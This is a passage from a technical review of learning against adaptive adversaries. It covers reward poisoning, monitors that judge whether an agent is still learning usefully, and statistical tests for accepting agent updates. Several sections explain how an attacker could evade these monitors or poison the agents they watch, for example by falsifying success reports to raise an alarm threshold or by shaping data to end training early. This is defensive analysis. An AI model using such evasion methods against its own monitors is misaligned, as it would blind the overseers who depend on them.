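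Minimising regret can even discourage good behaviour. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, give the example of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains in any round by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In their version, two players who minimise regret end up defecting and earn 0.2 each per round. Two players who start by cooperating and then copy each other's last move earn 0.6 each. Yet the cooperators' regret grows in proportion to T, because regret is calculated as if a player could have defected every time without losing the other's cooperation.

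### Adversaries with short memories

Guarantees become possible again if the adversary forgets. Arora and colleagues consider one whose behaviour depends only on the agent's current choice and its last m choices. Their agent makes a choice, keeps it for a batch of τ rounds and gives EXP3 only the average result. The first m rounds of a batch may still reflect the previous choice, but the rest show how the adversary responds to the current one. If R(n) limits the original algorithm's regret over n rounds, the batched version has:

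policy regret ≤ τ × R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

With longer batches, the adversary spends fewer rounds reacting to the agent's old choices, but the agent has fewer chances to learn. For EXP3 over T rounds, the best batch length grows as T^(1/3), and the policy regret grows as T^(2/3).

With five options, a memory of one round and T = 80,000, the agent keeps each choice for about 11 rounds, and the bound is 0.18 a round. EXP3's ordinary regret bound falls to 0.02 a round by 80,000 rounds, but this bound takes about 56 million rounds to get that low. With a memory of nine rounds, the bound is five times as large. Its growth rate can't be improved in general, because Dekel and colleagues later proved a matching lower bound for this kind of problem.

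Cursor's release cycle has a similar structure, because each Composer checkpoint serves users for about five hours before the next replaces it. Annoyance that fades within minutes mostly affects the score of the checkpoint that caused it. But a customer who leaves for good also affects every later checkpoint, which corresponds to an adversary with unlimited memory.

Limited memory may also be the wrong condition to assume in a long game. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues point out that an early move can change an opponent's reply, which changes the agent's next move, and so on, so the effects can last long after both players have forgotten the move. They therefore require that players with similar recent histories behave similarly.

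### Adversaries that react predictably

When each episode has many steps, limiting the adversary to a short memory is no longer enough to make learning efficient. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) shows which obstacles remain as it adds further assumptions.

If the adversary's rule for responding can change between episodes, an agent may need a number of episodes that grows exponentially with episode length. Even if the rule stays the same, the adversary can respond completely differently to two almost identical policies. The agent then learns nothing about one policy from trying another, and a game with just five states, ten steps and two actions has 2^50 deterministic policies, or about 10^15. Seeing the adversary's full strategy after every episode wouldn't help, because the agent still wouldn't know how the adversary would have responded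 to a different policy.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore also assume consistency. If two policies act the same way in a given state and step, the adversary must respond to both the same way there. An agent that sees the adversary's moves can then learn its responses piece by piece, and policy regret grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors.

They argue that a self-interested opponent would usually be consistent, since responding arbitrarily would not improve its own results. This is plausible for a rival trader, but less so for an attacker who mainly wants to stop the agent from learning and may accept a smaller immediate gain to be unpredictable. The algorithms also search an exponentially large set of policies, so the proof shows that there is enough information to learn from but does not provide a practical way to learn from it.

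*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends the result to agents that can't see the full state or the adversary's moves. The adversary must have limited memory and respond to small changes in the agent's policy with small changes in behaviour. The agent's observations must also reveal enough about the state within a fixed number of steps.

The agent chooses the policy that looks best under the most favourable model that fits its data. It keeps that policy for up to twice as long each time, but stops early if new data contradict the model. Policy regret again grows with √T, and no algorithm can improve on that rate, even against an adversary that never reacts. Arora also covers adversaries that never entirely forget, provided the influence of old policies fades geometrically. The guarantee does not cover adversaries that punish the agent permanently.

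### Adversaries that react mildly

The analysis of COMPASS-Hedge lets an adversary remember everything but limits how strongly it can keep reacting. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) assumes that the agent's past can change the average loss in round t by at most ε_t, and that these bounds add up to no more than a constant times √n over any stretch of n rounds. An adversary that punishes an early choice forever breaks this assumption, because it can change the loss by 1 in every round, for a total of n.

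The algorithm mixes a trusted baseline with a learning algorithm, much like the agent of Müller and colleagues that mostly plays an equilibrium strategy:

1. The learner starts with a small share of the decisions and a budget for its regret.
2. If the baseline falls far enough behind the best alternative, the algorithm roughly doubles the learner's share and restarts the learner.
3. If the learner's regret exceeds the budget, the algorithm at least doubles the budget, returns the learner to a small share and starts again.

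Total regret then grows with √T × (log T)², and regret relative to the baseline grows only with (log T)². If the losses are random but their averages never change, and one option is clearly best, total regret also grows only with (log T)². The user doesn't have to specify in advance which kind of environment the algorithm will face. But (log T)² is large in practice. It is about 127 at 80,000 rounds, so the general bound is weak unless the agent runs for much longer.

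The baseline guarantee compares the agent with the baseline only under the losses that actually occurred. If the agent had played only the baseline, the adversary might have reacted differently, and the assumption allows the total losses to differ by an amount proportional to √T. The agent could therefore fall that far behind the baseline played alone. The paper's main theorem states the guarantee for every environment, but the version proved in the appendix covers only adversaries that react mildly and random environments that don't change.

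COMPASS-Hedge requires information about the loss every option would have produced in each round. That is realistic for an investor, who can look up the prices of shares they didn't buy, but most deployed agents observe only the result of their own action. The paper leaves an extension to reinforcement learning for future work.

The paper's main adversarial test ran for 50,000 rounds against an opponent that alternated between two strategies on odd and even rounds, regardless of what the learner did. The test also lowered the threshold for moving away from the baseline to a twentieth of the value in the theorem. The average regret shrank as expected, but the test provides little evidence about adaptive adversaries or the exact algorithm the paper analysed.

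Another possible restriction limits how precisely an adversary can choose examples. *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* by Blanchard and Kpotufe (2025) studies programs that sort examples into two classes. Suppose the correct class depends on whether a number is above an unknown threshold. An adversary can make the program err every time by repeatedly choosing a number between the thresholds that are still possible and declaring the program's answer wrong. Some threshold always fits all the classes the adversary has declared correct.

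If the adversary can choose only the distribution that each number is drawn from, and every permitted distribution is spread out, the adversary can't keep placing numbers in an ever-narrower range. The program can then achieve low regret even if the adversary adapts. Blanchard and Kpotufe work out which restrictions are enough for this, but only for classification and ordinary regret. They suggest that similar ideas may extend to reinforcement learning.

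### When the rewards are false

EXP3's guarantee assumes that the agent sees its true return. If an attacker poisons the rewards, the guarantee still holds for the false returns, but what it implies for the true returns depends on how much the attacker can change the rewards.

Let c_t be the most by which the attacker would change the return of any policy in episode t, and let C be the sum of these amounts. The attacker can make the best policy look worse by up to C in total and the agent's own choices look better by up to C. As long as the false returns stay within the normal range, this gives:

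true regret ≤ 2H√(TK log K) + 2C

With five policies, 80,000 episodes and H = 1, the first term is about 1,600. An attacker with C = 400 adds at most 800, which raises the average from 0.02 to 0.03 per episode. If the attacker can change every return by 0.05, C grows with T and adds at most 0.1 per episode, however long the agent learns.

No algorithm can entirely remove the dependence on the attacker's budget, C. Suppose policy A earns 0.6 an episode, and policy B earns 0.4 in one world and 0.8 in another. In the second world, an attacker lowers B's returns to 0.4 until the budget runs out, which takes C/0.4 = 2.5C episodes. Until then, the agent can't tell which world it is in. In the first world, it loses 0.2 for each episode in which it uses B, and in the second, it loses 0.2 for each episode in which it uses A. Over the 2.5C episodes, the two losses add up to 0.5C, so the agent loses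 at least 0.25C in one of the worlds.

EXP3 can run without an estimate of C, but developers need one to calculate the guarantee. Capping each user's influence helps with that estimate. With Tab's simplified reward and the earlier cap of five responses per account, 40 fake accounts could add at most 200 to C.

The sum must include changes the attacker was ready to make but didn't need to. Otherwise it can stay small while the agent's losses keep growing, as in the earlier two-action example.

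Nika, Singla and Radanovic (2023), in *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning*, allow the attacker an unlimited budget but give the defender more information. Many defences have a setting that someone must choose, such as how unusual a reward must be before a filter rejects it. Their algorithm, Exp3-DARP, uses EXP3 to choose among D such settings:

1. The attacker sees the true reward function and alters it, using one of several attack settings.
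2. The defender sees the altered version, draws a defence setting and calculates a policy.
3. The defender learns how well that policy scored under the true rewards, and EXP3 updates the probabilities of the settings.
4. The attacker sees the policy and how the defender chooses its settings, then adapts.

The defender's regret relative to the best single setting grows no faster than √(TD log D). In the worst case, it would grow with √T even if the defender learned the full true reward function after each round. If the true rewards vary randomly around fixed averages, a second algorithm does better, especially when the attacker changes its strategy slowly.

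Step 3 is demanding because the defender must get an honest score after every round. Cursor might get these scores by having trusted programmers review a sample of suggestions, but users' votes wouldn't provide them. The defender must also know the form of the attack. Nika and colleagues prove that defences which ignore the attack's structure and the poisoned rewards can have regret that grows in proportion to T against an attacker that keeps learning. They compare all the settings against the same sequence of attacks, so the guarantee doesn't account for how the attacker would have responded to a different defence.

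### Assumptions and guarantees compared

The growth rates below leave out constants and, except for COMPASS-Hedge, logarithmic factors.

| Method or setting | Main assumptions | Guarantee | What it leaves unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXP3 with K prepared policies | True returns | Average regret of at most 2H√(K log K / T) + gap | Attacks that no prepared policy handles well; losses from the adversary's reactions |
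| Any algorithm, unrestricted adversary | None | No general guarantee that policy regret grows more slowly than T | Permanent punishment of an early choice |
| EXP3 in batches | The adversary remembers only the last m choices | Policy regret grows with T^(2/3) | Long memories; short deployments |
| Many-step games with visible states and moves | Limited memory; an unchanging and consistent response rule | Policy regret grows with √T | Erratic adversaries; large games, because of the computation |
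| Many-step games with hidden states | Limited or fading memory; smooth responses; informative observations | Policy regret grows with √T | Sudden changes in response to small changes in policy |
| COMPASS-Hedge | Mild total reactions; the agent sees every option's loss | Regret grows with √T × (log T)² overall and (log T)² against the baseline | Strong, lasting reactions; agents that see only their own results |
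| EXP3 with corrupted returns | Total corruption of at most C | Regret of at most 2H√(TK log K) + 2C | Attackers whose budget grows with T |
| Exp3-DARP | A known form of attack; an honest score after each round | Regret grows with √T | Unfamiliar attacks; systems with no trustworthy score |

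## Can an agent tell whether it is still learning usefully?

Exp3-DARP requires a trustworthy score after every round, which most deployed agents don't have. Researchers have looked for warning signs that an agent, or a program monitoring it, can calculate from the agent's experience. Several of these signals show whether an agent is still learning something, but without trustworthy information about the task, none can show whether what it learns is useful.

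### Changing, predicting better and doing better

An agent can change its policy without improving its predictions, and even better predictions may not improve its performance at the task. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who circle the equilibrium keep changing their policies without getting any closer to it. An agent that learns to predict its opponent more accurately can also become easier to exploit if it responds by settling on paper. It therefore matters whether a signal measures change in the policy, a drop in prediction error, or improvement at the task.

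Change is the easiest to measure, since a program can compare the agent's action probabilities before and after an update. But it is weak evidence of learning, because a network that has lost plasticity may keep changing its weights while its errors stay the same.

The earlier plasticity test by Lewandowski and colleagues goes further and measures whether continued learning reduces error, using a frozen copy of the agent's predictor for comparison:

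benefit of continued learning = the frozen copy's total squared error − the learning predictor's total squared error

The agent observed only its own actions. The most successful networks kept the benefit high by producing a shifting wave of actions, which a simple predictor could follow only if it kept learning. The agent always had more to learn, but nothing it learned was useful outside the test. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that such an agent could also learn useful behaviour of similar complexity.

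### Why progress is a better guide than surprise

Learning progress is the rate at which an agent's error is falling. The idea comes from research on artificial curiosity, which gives agents an extra reward for exploring. In the simplest version, the agent earns this reward when its predictions are wrong, so it seeks out whatever it doesn't yet understand. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) pointed out that such an agent gets stuck on anything inherently unpredictable, because its predictions there stay wrong however long it practises.

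Schmidhuber instead rewarded the agent when an update made its predictions more reliable and took reward away when an update made them less reliable. One network predicted how the environment would react, and a second learned how reliable those predictions were. In a simulated, partly random world with 100 states, the prediction error fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration.

Suppose an agent estimates the probability that a light will be on, and its error is the squared difference between its estimate and the result (1 for on, 0 for off). If the light flickers at random, with on and off equally likely, the best estimate is 50%. The error is then 0.25 every time, and further learning can't lower the average error.

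| What the agent watches | Error in three successive rounds | Reward for surprise in round 3 | Learning progress in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flicker | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Learnable pattern | 0.25, 0.12, 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Light that is always off | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that seeks surprise will watch random flicker forever, while one that seeks progress will watch a learnable pattern until it has learned it, then move on. Schmidhuber's later essay *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007) describes two similar extremes in which an agent has nothing to learn, either because it always stays in the dark or because it sits in front of a screen of white noise.

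*Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) adds that errors can stay high because the predictor isn't powerful enough to learn the pattern, in which case progress is also zero. An agent whose progress has stopped may therefore have mastered its task, encountered pure noise or reached the limits of its predictor, and progress alone isn't enough to tell which.

The idea later spread through robotics. *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms* describes a classification by Oudeyer and Kaplan, in which "knowledge-based" motivation depends on how well a robot can model its environment. The reward can be proportional to how much the robot's predictions improve.

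Measuring progress is harder than defining it, because noise makes errors rise and fall by chance. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, address this by comparing the current error with an average of earlier ones:

1. One network predicts the next observation, and the agent records the logarithm of its error.
2. A second network learns what error to expect in each situation from the version of the first network before its latest update.
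3. At each step, the agent's extra reward is this expected old error minus the actual new one.

The reward uses a logarithm, so halving the error gives a reward of about 0.69 whether the error falls from 0.4 to 0.2 or from 0.04 to 0.02. Hou and colleagues prove that a comparison with a single earlier network can be negative even when the agent has learned something, so they use an average. For a simplified form of random noise, they also prove that the reward is at least proportional to the information gained, and that it is zero only when the agent has learned nothing. The proof sets no upper limit on the reward, so a large reward doesn't guarantee that the agent learned a lot.

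In noisy test environments, their agent explored more of a simulated maze and scored higher in Atari games than agents using earlier methods. The noise was random, so the tests don't show what would happen if an adversary designed the noise to distract the agent.

### When a model stops learning from its own output

In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) study when further training stops helping language models that train on their own output, with one part of the system writing questions and another answering them. Performance typically rises at first and then falls. In the basic version, accuracy on a maths test peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and fell to 28.9% by round 15. Over the same period, training was still changing the model, but mainly by narrowing what it could do. The average number of different correct solutions it found for each problem fell from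 2.6 to 1.4.

Their signal, called learnable information gain, measures how much each round's questions and answers differ from the previous round's:

1. Fit a small language model to the text from the previous round.
2. Use it to score the text from both rounds. A text's score is the average negative log-probability of its tokens, so unexpected text scores higher.
3. Subtract the previous round's average score from the new round's.

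Training stops when the gain stays below a tenth of its first-round value for two rounds in a row. For example, if the first gain were 0.30, consecutive gains of 0.02 and 0.01 would end training.

In the basic version, the gain reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. Four other signals, including the variation in rewards and the randomness of the policy, gave no clear warning. The researchers then compared several stopping rules across six training methods:

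| Stopping rule | Needs a test with known answers | Average accuracy | Average round chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always run 15 rounds | No | 39.01% | 15 |
| Stop after two rounds of low gain | No | 46.32% | 6.3 |
| Stop when accuracy on held-out questions hasn't improved for two rounds | Yes | 47.01% | 7.7 |
| Choose the best checkpoint in hindsight | Yes | 47.15% | 7.7 |

Choosing a checkpoint by the gain captured most of the benefit of stopping early, but testing on held-out questions led to a better checkpoint for five of the six methods and the same one for the other. The gain is therefore a reasonable substitute when developers lack a trustworthy test, but it doesn't justify going without one.

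The signal also needs an up-to-date reference. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues switched the main model from maths to programming partway through training. When they kept the small model fitted to maths, the alarm came two rounds after performance peaked, probably because programming text still registered as new. When they refitted the small model to the first round of programming text, the alarm came one round before the peak.

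Despite its name, the gain measures novelty rather than how much a model can learn. If the small model fits the previous round perfectly:

gain = KL divergence of the new text from the old + entropy of the new text − entropy of the old text

Entropy measures how varied the text is, so random text can produce a high gain. Suppose a program applied the same formula to the moves of a rock-paper-scissors opponent who plays at random for a while and then always plays rock. A model fitted to the random moves gives each move a probability of one third, so a run of rocks is no more surprising under that model than the earlier moves were. The gain is therefore zero, even though the agent could now learn to win every game. If the opponent then returns to random play, the gain is large when there is nothing to learn.

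Wang and colleagues designed the signal for text that a model generates itself, not for opponents, and they acknowledge that new material may not be useful. To choose extra maths problems from outside sources, they add a second score that is higher for problems similar to those the model gets wrong. Training on problems chosen with both scores raised average accuracy across seven maths tests from 53.55% to 55.67%. Computing the second score requires knowing which of the model's answers are correct, so judging usefulness again requires information that novelty can't provide.

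### Measuring the link between actions and outcomes

Another signal measures how closely an agent's observations and actions are linked to what happens next. Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *The Informational Cost of Agency*, call it bipredictability. Let S be what the agent observes, A its action and S′ the next observation:

P = MI(S, A; S′) / (H(S) + H(A) + H(S′))

H is entropy in bits. A fair coin flip has 1 bit of entropy, and something that never changes has 0. MI is mutual information, which here is how much knowing S and A reduces uncertainty about S′.

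P can't exceed 0.5. Its numerator, the mutual information, is at most H(S′) and at most H(S) + H(A). Its denominator is the sum of these two bounds, and the smaller of two numbers is never more than half their sum.

For example, suppose a button toggles a light. The agent presses the button at random half the time, and the light is on half the time, so S, A and S′ each have 1 bit of entropy. The current state and the agent's action determine the light's next state, so the mutual information is 1 bit and P = 1/3.

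| Situation | Mutual information | P |
|---|---|---|
| The button works | 1 bit | 0.33 |
| The light ends up in the wrong state 10% of the time | 0.53 bits | 0.18 |
| The button is dead, and the light blinks on and off by itself | 1 bit | 0.33 |

P falls when the button becomes unreliable. But when the button dies and the light starts blinking, the agent loses all control, yet P has the same value as when everything worked, because the light's next state is again fully predictable.

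Trained agents in the main experiment had an average P of 0.33. Hafez and colleagues attribute the shortfall from 0.5 to agency, since actions that depend on observations use up part of the total entropy. But the light example gives the same value, even though its agent presses the button without looking. If conditions are steady, H(S′) equals H(S), so P can be at most H(S) / (2H(S) + H(A)). This limit is below 0.5 whenever the actions vary, whether or not they depend on observations, so a value near a third is weak evidence that agency explains the shortfall.

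### What the bipredictability monitor detected

The monitor, which Hafez and colleagues call an Information Digital Twin, is a separate program that sees the agent's observations and actions but not its weights or rewards. It tracks P and three related quantities:

- the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the observation and action are known
- the uncertainty about the observation and action that remains once the outcome is known
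- the difference between the two

With the light, all three are the same for the working button as for the dead one.

The researchers tested the monitor on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot. They trained 21 agents, froze their policies and ran each agent through eight disturbances, for 168 trials. The disturbances included noisy sensors, noisy motors, an outside force and 10% stronger gravity. Each trial lasted 50 episodes, and the disturbance started in the fifteenth. The monitor calculated its metrics over windows of 300 steps, starting a new window every 50 steps. It raised an alarm if any metric moved more than three standard deviations from its earlier average.

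| Signal | Disturbances detected | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the monitor's four metrics | 89.3% | 42 windows |
| P alone | 73.2% | 74 windows |
| Reward | 44.0% | 184 windows |

A delay of 42 windows is about two episodes, and 184 windows is about nine. So the monitor could give developers useful early warning, particularly when an agent compensates for a fault well enough to keep its reward up for a while.

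The comparison favours the monitor because it can raise an alarm on any of four metrics, while reward is a single metric. Each disturbance is followed by about 700 windows, or about 2,800 readings across the four metrics. If the readings were normally distributed, about eight would cross the threshold by chance, compared with about two for reward. Neighbouring windows overlap, so these crossings would cluster, and many undisturbed runs might have none. Hafez and colleagues report no separate test of false alarms on undisturbed runs. Comparing P alone with reward is fairer, and P still detected far more disturbances.

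The frozen policies make the results easier to interpret, since only the disturbance could have changed the agent's situation. But the results don't show whether the monitor works on an agent that is still learning. Learning changes an agent's actions, which can shift all four metrics even when nothing is wrong. The disturbances also followed fixed settings, and no adversary chose them to avoid detection. The design includes a controller that would filter the agent's observations or dampen its actions after an alarm, but the researchers haven't tested it.

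In the companion theory paper *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026) present P as a way for agents to assess their own learning. They argue that an intelligent system must learn, monitor whether its learning is still effective, and change what it observes or does when it isn't. By their definition, current agents only learn. But the definition counts self-monitoring only if the agent calculates P, so Schmidhuber's 1991 agent, which tracked whether its predictions were improving, wouldn't qualify.

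The companion paper also shows that P is a poor measure of usefulness, because a conversation can be consistent without being good. When language models conversed under 34 test conditions, P correlated with a measure of the conversation's consistency in 29 of them, but with another model's ratings of its quality in only 15.

### A monitor that learns from results

A monitor can get closer to measuring usefulness if it receives the outcome of each task. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) applies this to robot policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. During a run, the monitor estimates the risk of failure from the policy's internal activity. After the run, it receives the actual result, success or failure, and updates only the last layer of its own network. The update also pulls this layer towards its original weights, so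 a few odd results can't change it much.

The test replayed 434 recorded runs of four robot policies on real arms, including unannounced switches to a new task or policy version. The table shows how often the monitor gave a failed run a higher risk score than a successful run of the same task, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Runs | Frozen monitor | Learning monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Before any switch | 0.62 | 0.56 |
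| All runs after a switch | 0.536 | 0.656 |
| First ten runs after a switch | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Runs 21 to 30 after a switch | 0.51 | 0.71 |

Learning slightly reduced performance while nothing changed and improved it by more after a switch, but the improvement took more than ten runs to appear. Restarting from scratch at the exact moment of the switch scored 0.613, so the older experience was still useful. In simulations with changes such as dimmer light or a moved camera, the learning monitor outscored the frozen one in four of five sets of tests, by 0.02 to 0.05.

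The robot policies didn't learn during these runs. But each task had its own fine-tuned policy, so switching tasks also replaced the weights that the monitor tracked. This is more like releasing a new checkpoint than continual learning, and it suggests that developers who update an agent in batches should update its monitor too.

The monitor depends on accurate reports of success and failure. In a smaller test, Jadhav and colleagues gave it the wrong result for a randomly chosen fifth of runs. Its score on the real robots fell by 0.036, a little under a third of its advantage over the frozen monitor. An attacker could do more damage with the same number of false results by choosing which ones to falsify.

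The test also did not affect the alarm threshold, because the false results reached only the part of the monitor that calculates risk. The threshold rises by 0.045 after a false alarm and falls by 0.005 after a success with no alarm, which keeps false alarms at about 10% of successful runs. If someone could report failures as successes, ten such reports, each for a run that had set off the alarm, would raise the threshold by 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. The monitor would then miss many real failures.

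### Noise, useless patterns and poisoning

Three cases are especially hard for these signals. The environment may contain noise that nobody can learn to predict. An opponent may offer patterns that the agent can learn but that don't help with its task. An attacker may poison the agent's data so that it quickly learns the wrong thing. The studies tested some forms of noise, but most of the other entries below are inferred from how each signal works.

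| Signal | Noise | Learnable but useless patterns | Poisoning that works quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Stays high | High until the agent learns each pattern | High, then falls |
| Learning progress | Zero on average | High as long as new patterns appear | High |
| Learnable information gain | Can be high when the noise starts, then zero if it stays the same | Usually high for new patterns | Can be high if the false data look new |
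| Bipredictability | Often raises an alarm when the noise starts | May stay normal if outcomes remain predictable | Doesn't include rewards, so reacts only if behaviour or observations change |
| Learning failure monitor | Somewhat less accurate if the noise affects reported results | Little affected if task results stay the same | Can learn from false results |

Learning progress handles pure noise well, but an opponent can exploit it with useless patterns. In an online game, for example, an opponent could vary the time it takes to move according to a pattern, then start a new pattern once the agent has learned the old one. Like many curious agents, Hou and colleagues' agent maximises a combined reward:

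total reward = task reward + β × learning progress

Suppose studying the opponent's timing brings learning progress of 0.08 a round but no task reward, while concentrating on the game earns a task reward of 0.05 and no progress. The agent will study the timing whenever β, the weight on learning progress, is above 0.625. Setting β to zero removes the distraction but also the agent's curiosity. If developers use learning progress only as a health check, studying the timing can still make the agent look healthy while its play gets worse.

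Poisoning can make learning progress look best at the moment when the agent is going wrong. Take the earlier agent that chooses between a good action worth 0.6 and a bad one worth 0.4, and suppose it already knows both values. An attacker now lowers the good action's reward to 0.3. Each time the agent tries an action, it moves its estimate halfway towards the reward it receives:

| Trial | Action | Expected reward | Reward received | Squared error | True reward |
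|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.6 |
| 2 | Good | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.0225 | 0.6 |
| 3 | Bad | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

After two false rewards, the agent values the good action at 0.375 and switches to the bad one. Its error has fallen to zero in three trials, and its true reward has dropped by a third. The agent cannot distinguish the false rewards from a real change in the good action's value using only its own record. Developers could tell the difference with even a few untampered measurements of that value.

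### An attacker who knows the signal

None of these studies tests against an attacker who knows which signal the agent or its developers rely on. Hou and colleagues used random noise, Hafez and colleagues used preset disturbances, and Jadhav and colleagues falsified results at random. Wang and colleagues included no attacker.

An attacker who knew the signal could try to keep an agent learning when it should stop, or make it stop when it should continue. If a system used Wang and colleagues' rule on data from the public, an attacker who supplied most of the data could prolong training by making each round look new. The attacker could instead fill two rounds with repetitive data to end training before the agent learned a defence.

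An attacker could try to evade the bipredictability monitor by keeping every metric within three standard deviations of normal. The monitor sets its baseline once, so an attacker couldn't shift it gradually, which is how the boiling-frog attack works against traffic detectors. But a fixed baseline suits a frozen policy. An agent that keeps learning will eventually move away from the baseline for good reasons, and developers would then have to update it with recent data that the attacker may have influenced.

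## When should an agent accept an update, undo it or ask for help?

A monitor's alarm is useful only if someone can act on it. Developers can test an update before releasing it, restore an earlier checkpoint if the update goes wrong, or have the agent ask for help before it makes a permanent mistake. Statistical methods can limit the risk in each case, but their guarantees hold only if the test results or advice are genuine. Many also require opponents to behave the same way after the test as during it.

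### Testing an update before release

The simplest rule is to accept an update if it earns a higher return than the old policy in a trial, but a worse policy can easily do better in a short trial because returns vary by chance. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, propose a stricter rule. The agent switches to a new policy only if a lower confidence bound on its return reaches a level the user has chosen, such as the old policy's return. At 95% confidence, a policy whose true return is below this level has at most a 5% chance of being accepted.

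Suppose the old policy earns 100 per episode. The new one averages 104 in a trial, with a standard deviation of 40 between episodes. For a reasonably long trial:

lower bound = average return − 1.645 × standard deviation / √(number of episodes)

With 400 episodes, the bound is about 100.7 and the update passes. With 100 episodes, it is about 97.4 and the update fails, although the estimated improvement is the same. An update with an average return of 104 needs at least 271 episodes to pass, and one with an average of 101 would need more than 4,300. These figures treat the old return as known. If developers had estimated it from another 400 episodes with the same spread, the update with the four-point improvement would fail because of the extra uncertainty.

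Running an untested policy for hundreds of episodes could do harm. Thomas and colleagues avoid this by estimating the new policy's return from episodes that the old one played. They multiply each episode's return by the new policy's probability of taking the same actions, divided by the old policy's. If the new policy was twice as likely to make each of ten choices, the return is multiplied by 1,024. A few episodes can therefore dominate the estimate, and a reliable bound on the new policy's return has to allow for this.

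The researchers compared three ways to calculate the bound. The most cautious makes no assumption about how the weighted returns vary. In Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a weak car must build up speed to climb a hill, it needed 900 episodes to find an improvement, or 400 with a safeguard against overfitting. Another, which repeatedly resamples the data, found improvements with as few as 50 episodes, but it can exceed the permitted error rate. In practice, all three wrongly approved a policy in fewer than 0.6% of Mountain Car trials, and never in the other two tasks.

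Developers must test a candidate on data they did not use to choose it. Thomas and colleagues use a fifth of the episodes to find one promising policy and the rest to test it. If developers tested two candidates on the same data and accepted whichever passed, the chance of an error could double from 5% to 10%.

A test can also set a limit on a specific harm. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) describes a program that adjusts a diabetes treatment. The program may change the treatment only if the change is unlikely to make dangerously low blood sugar more common, and it must keep two settings within ranges chosen by a specialist. A similar limit could have blocked the updates that taught Composer to avoid editing code.

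### Why repeated tests let bad updates through

An agent that keeps learning needs a new test for every update. If 20 updates are all slightly worse than the old policy, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

Thomas and colleagues originally wrote that the chance of ever accepting a bad policy would stay below twice the error rate of a single test. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this bound to the number of tests times the error rate, up to a maximum of 1. For 20 tests at 5%, the corrected bound is 100%, which guarantees nothing. If the tests were independent, the bound would be 64%, but they share some training data, and Thomas leaves open whether the lower bound still holds.

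Reusing a small test set makes the problem worse. *PACE* (2026) studies language-model agents that rewrite their own instructions and keep any change that raises their score. If 20 versions of an agent all had a true accuracy of 50%, the highest scorer on a 100-question test would appear about nine points better than it is, purely by chance. An agent that always keeps the highest-scoring version will keep changing itself in response to noise, even if no real improvement is available. *PACE* proposes a statistical test that stays valid however often the agent looks at the same data.

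Developers can also divide the permitted error among the tests. To keep the total chance of an error below 5% over 20 updates, each test could have an error rate of 0.25%. The four-point improvement would then need 788 episodes instead of 271. If nobody knows how many updates there will be, each can receive a smaller share of the permitted error than the last. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) uses this approach and also corrects for how an update changes the conditions in which the agent is judged. The paper acknowledges that the agent may go on rejecting updates indefinitely.

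*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) proposes a looser standard, which limits the expected share of accepted updates that cause an unacceptable loss. A limit of 5% would allow an average of up to five harmful updates in every 100 accepted. The standard makes sense if developers can quickly undo a bad update, but not if a single one could cause permanent harm.

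### How small losses add up

Developers often accept a slightly lower return in exchange for another benefit, such as a faster response. Suppose they allow each update to lower the return by up to 1% compared with the previous version. Thirty updates that each lower it by 0.5% could all pass, and together they would reduce it by about 14%, since 0.995^30 ≈ 0.86.

Comparing each update with a fixed reference checkpoint prevents this. The first two updates would together lose just under 1%, and the third would bring the total loss to about 1.5% and fail. The same comparison helps against gradual poisoning.

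But a fixed reference becomes too low as the agent improves. If the return has risen from 100 to 130, an update could lose all of that gain and still meet a reference of 100. Thomas and colleagues kept the reference fixed in their experiments, but they note that a user could raise it to match the best policy found so far. Developers could keep both the fixed reference and the raised one, and replace the raised one only when a new policy has clearly beaten it.

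The reference checkpoint also needs to be rerun each time an update is tested, rather than judged by its old score. If opponents have become stronger, a new policy that scores 95 today may be better than an old one that scored 100 last year. The test should also include old opponents, to check whether the new policy has forgotten how to play against them.

Small losses are hard to measure. With the earlier standard deviation of 40, developers would need about 17,000 episodes to confirm that a policy averaging 99.5 is within 1% of one known to earn 100. A company with millions of users can collect that much data quickly, but a hospital or a network defender may not be able to.

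### An opponent that waits for the test to end

All these tests use past results to predict future ones. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are only approximate if the environment changes. An adversary can exploit this by deliberately losing during the test and attacking as soon as the agent adopts the new policy.

Lyu and Xu (2026), in *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent*, study a player who tries out a strategy in practice games, decides when to stop, and then either selects the strategy for the next game or abstains. The selection is correct if the strategy's chance of winning the next game is at least a set target. The opponent sees every practice result and can respond before the next game, so the player never observes the strategy's chance of winning that game.

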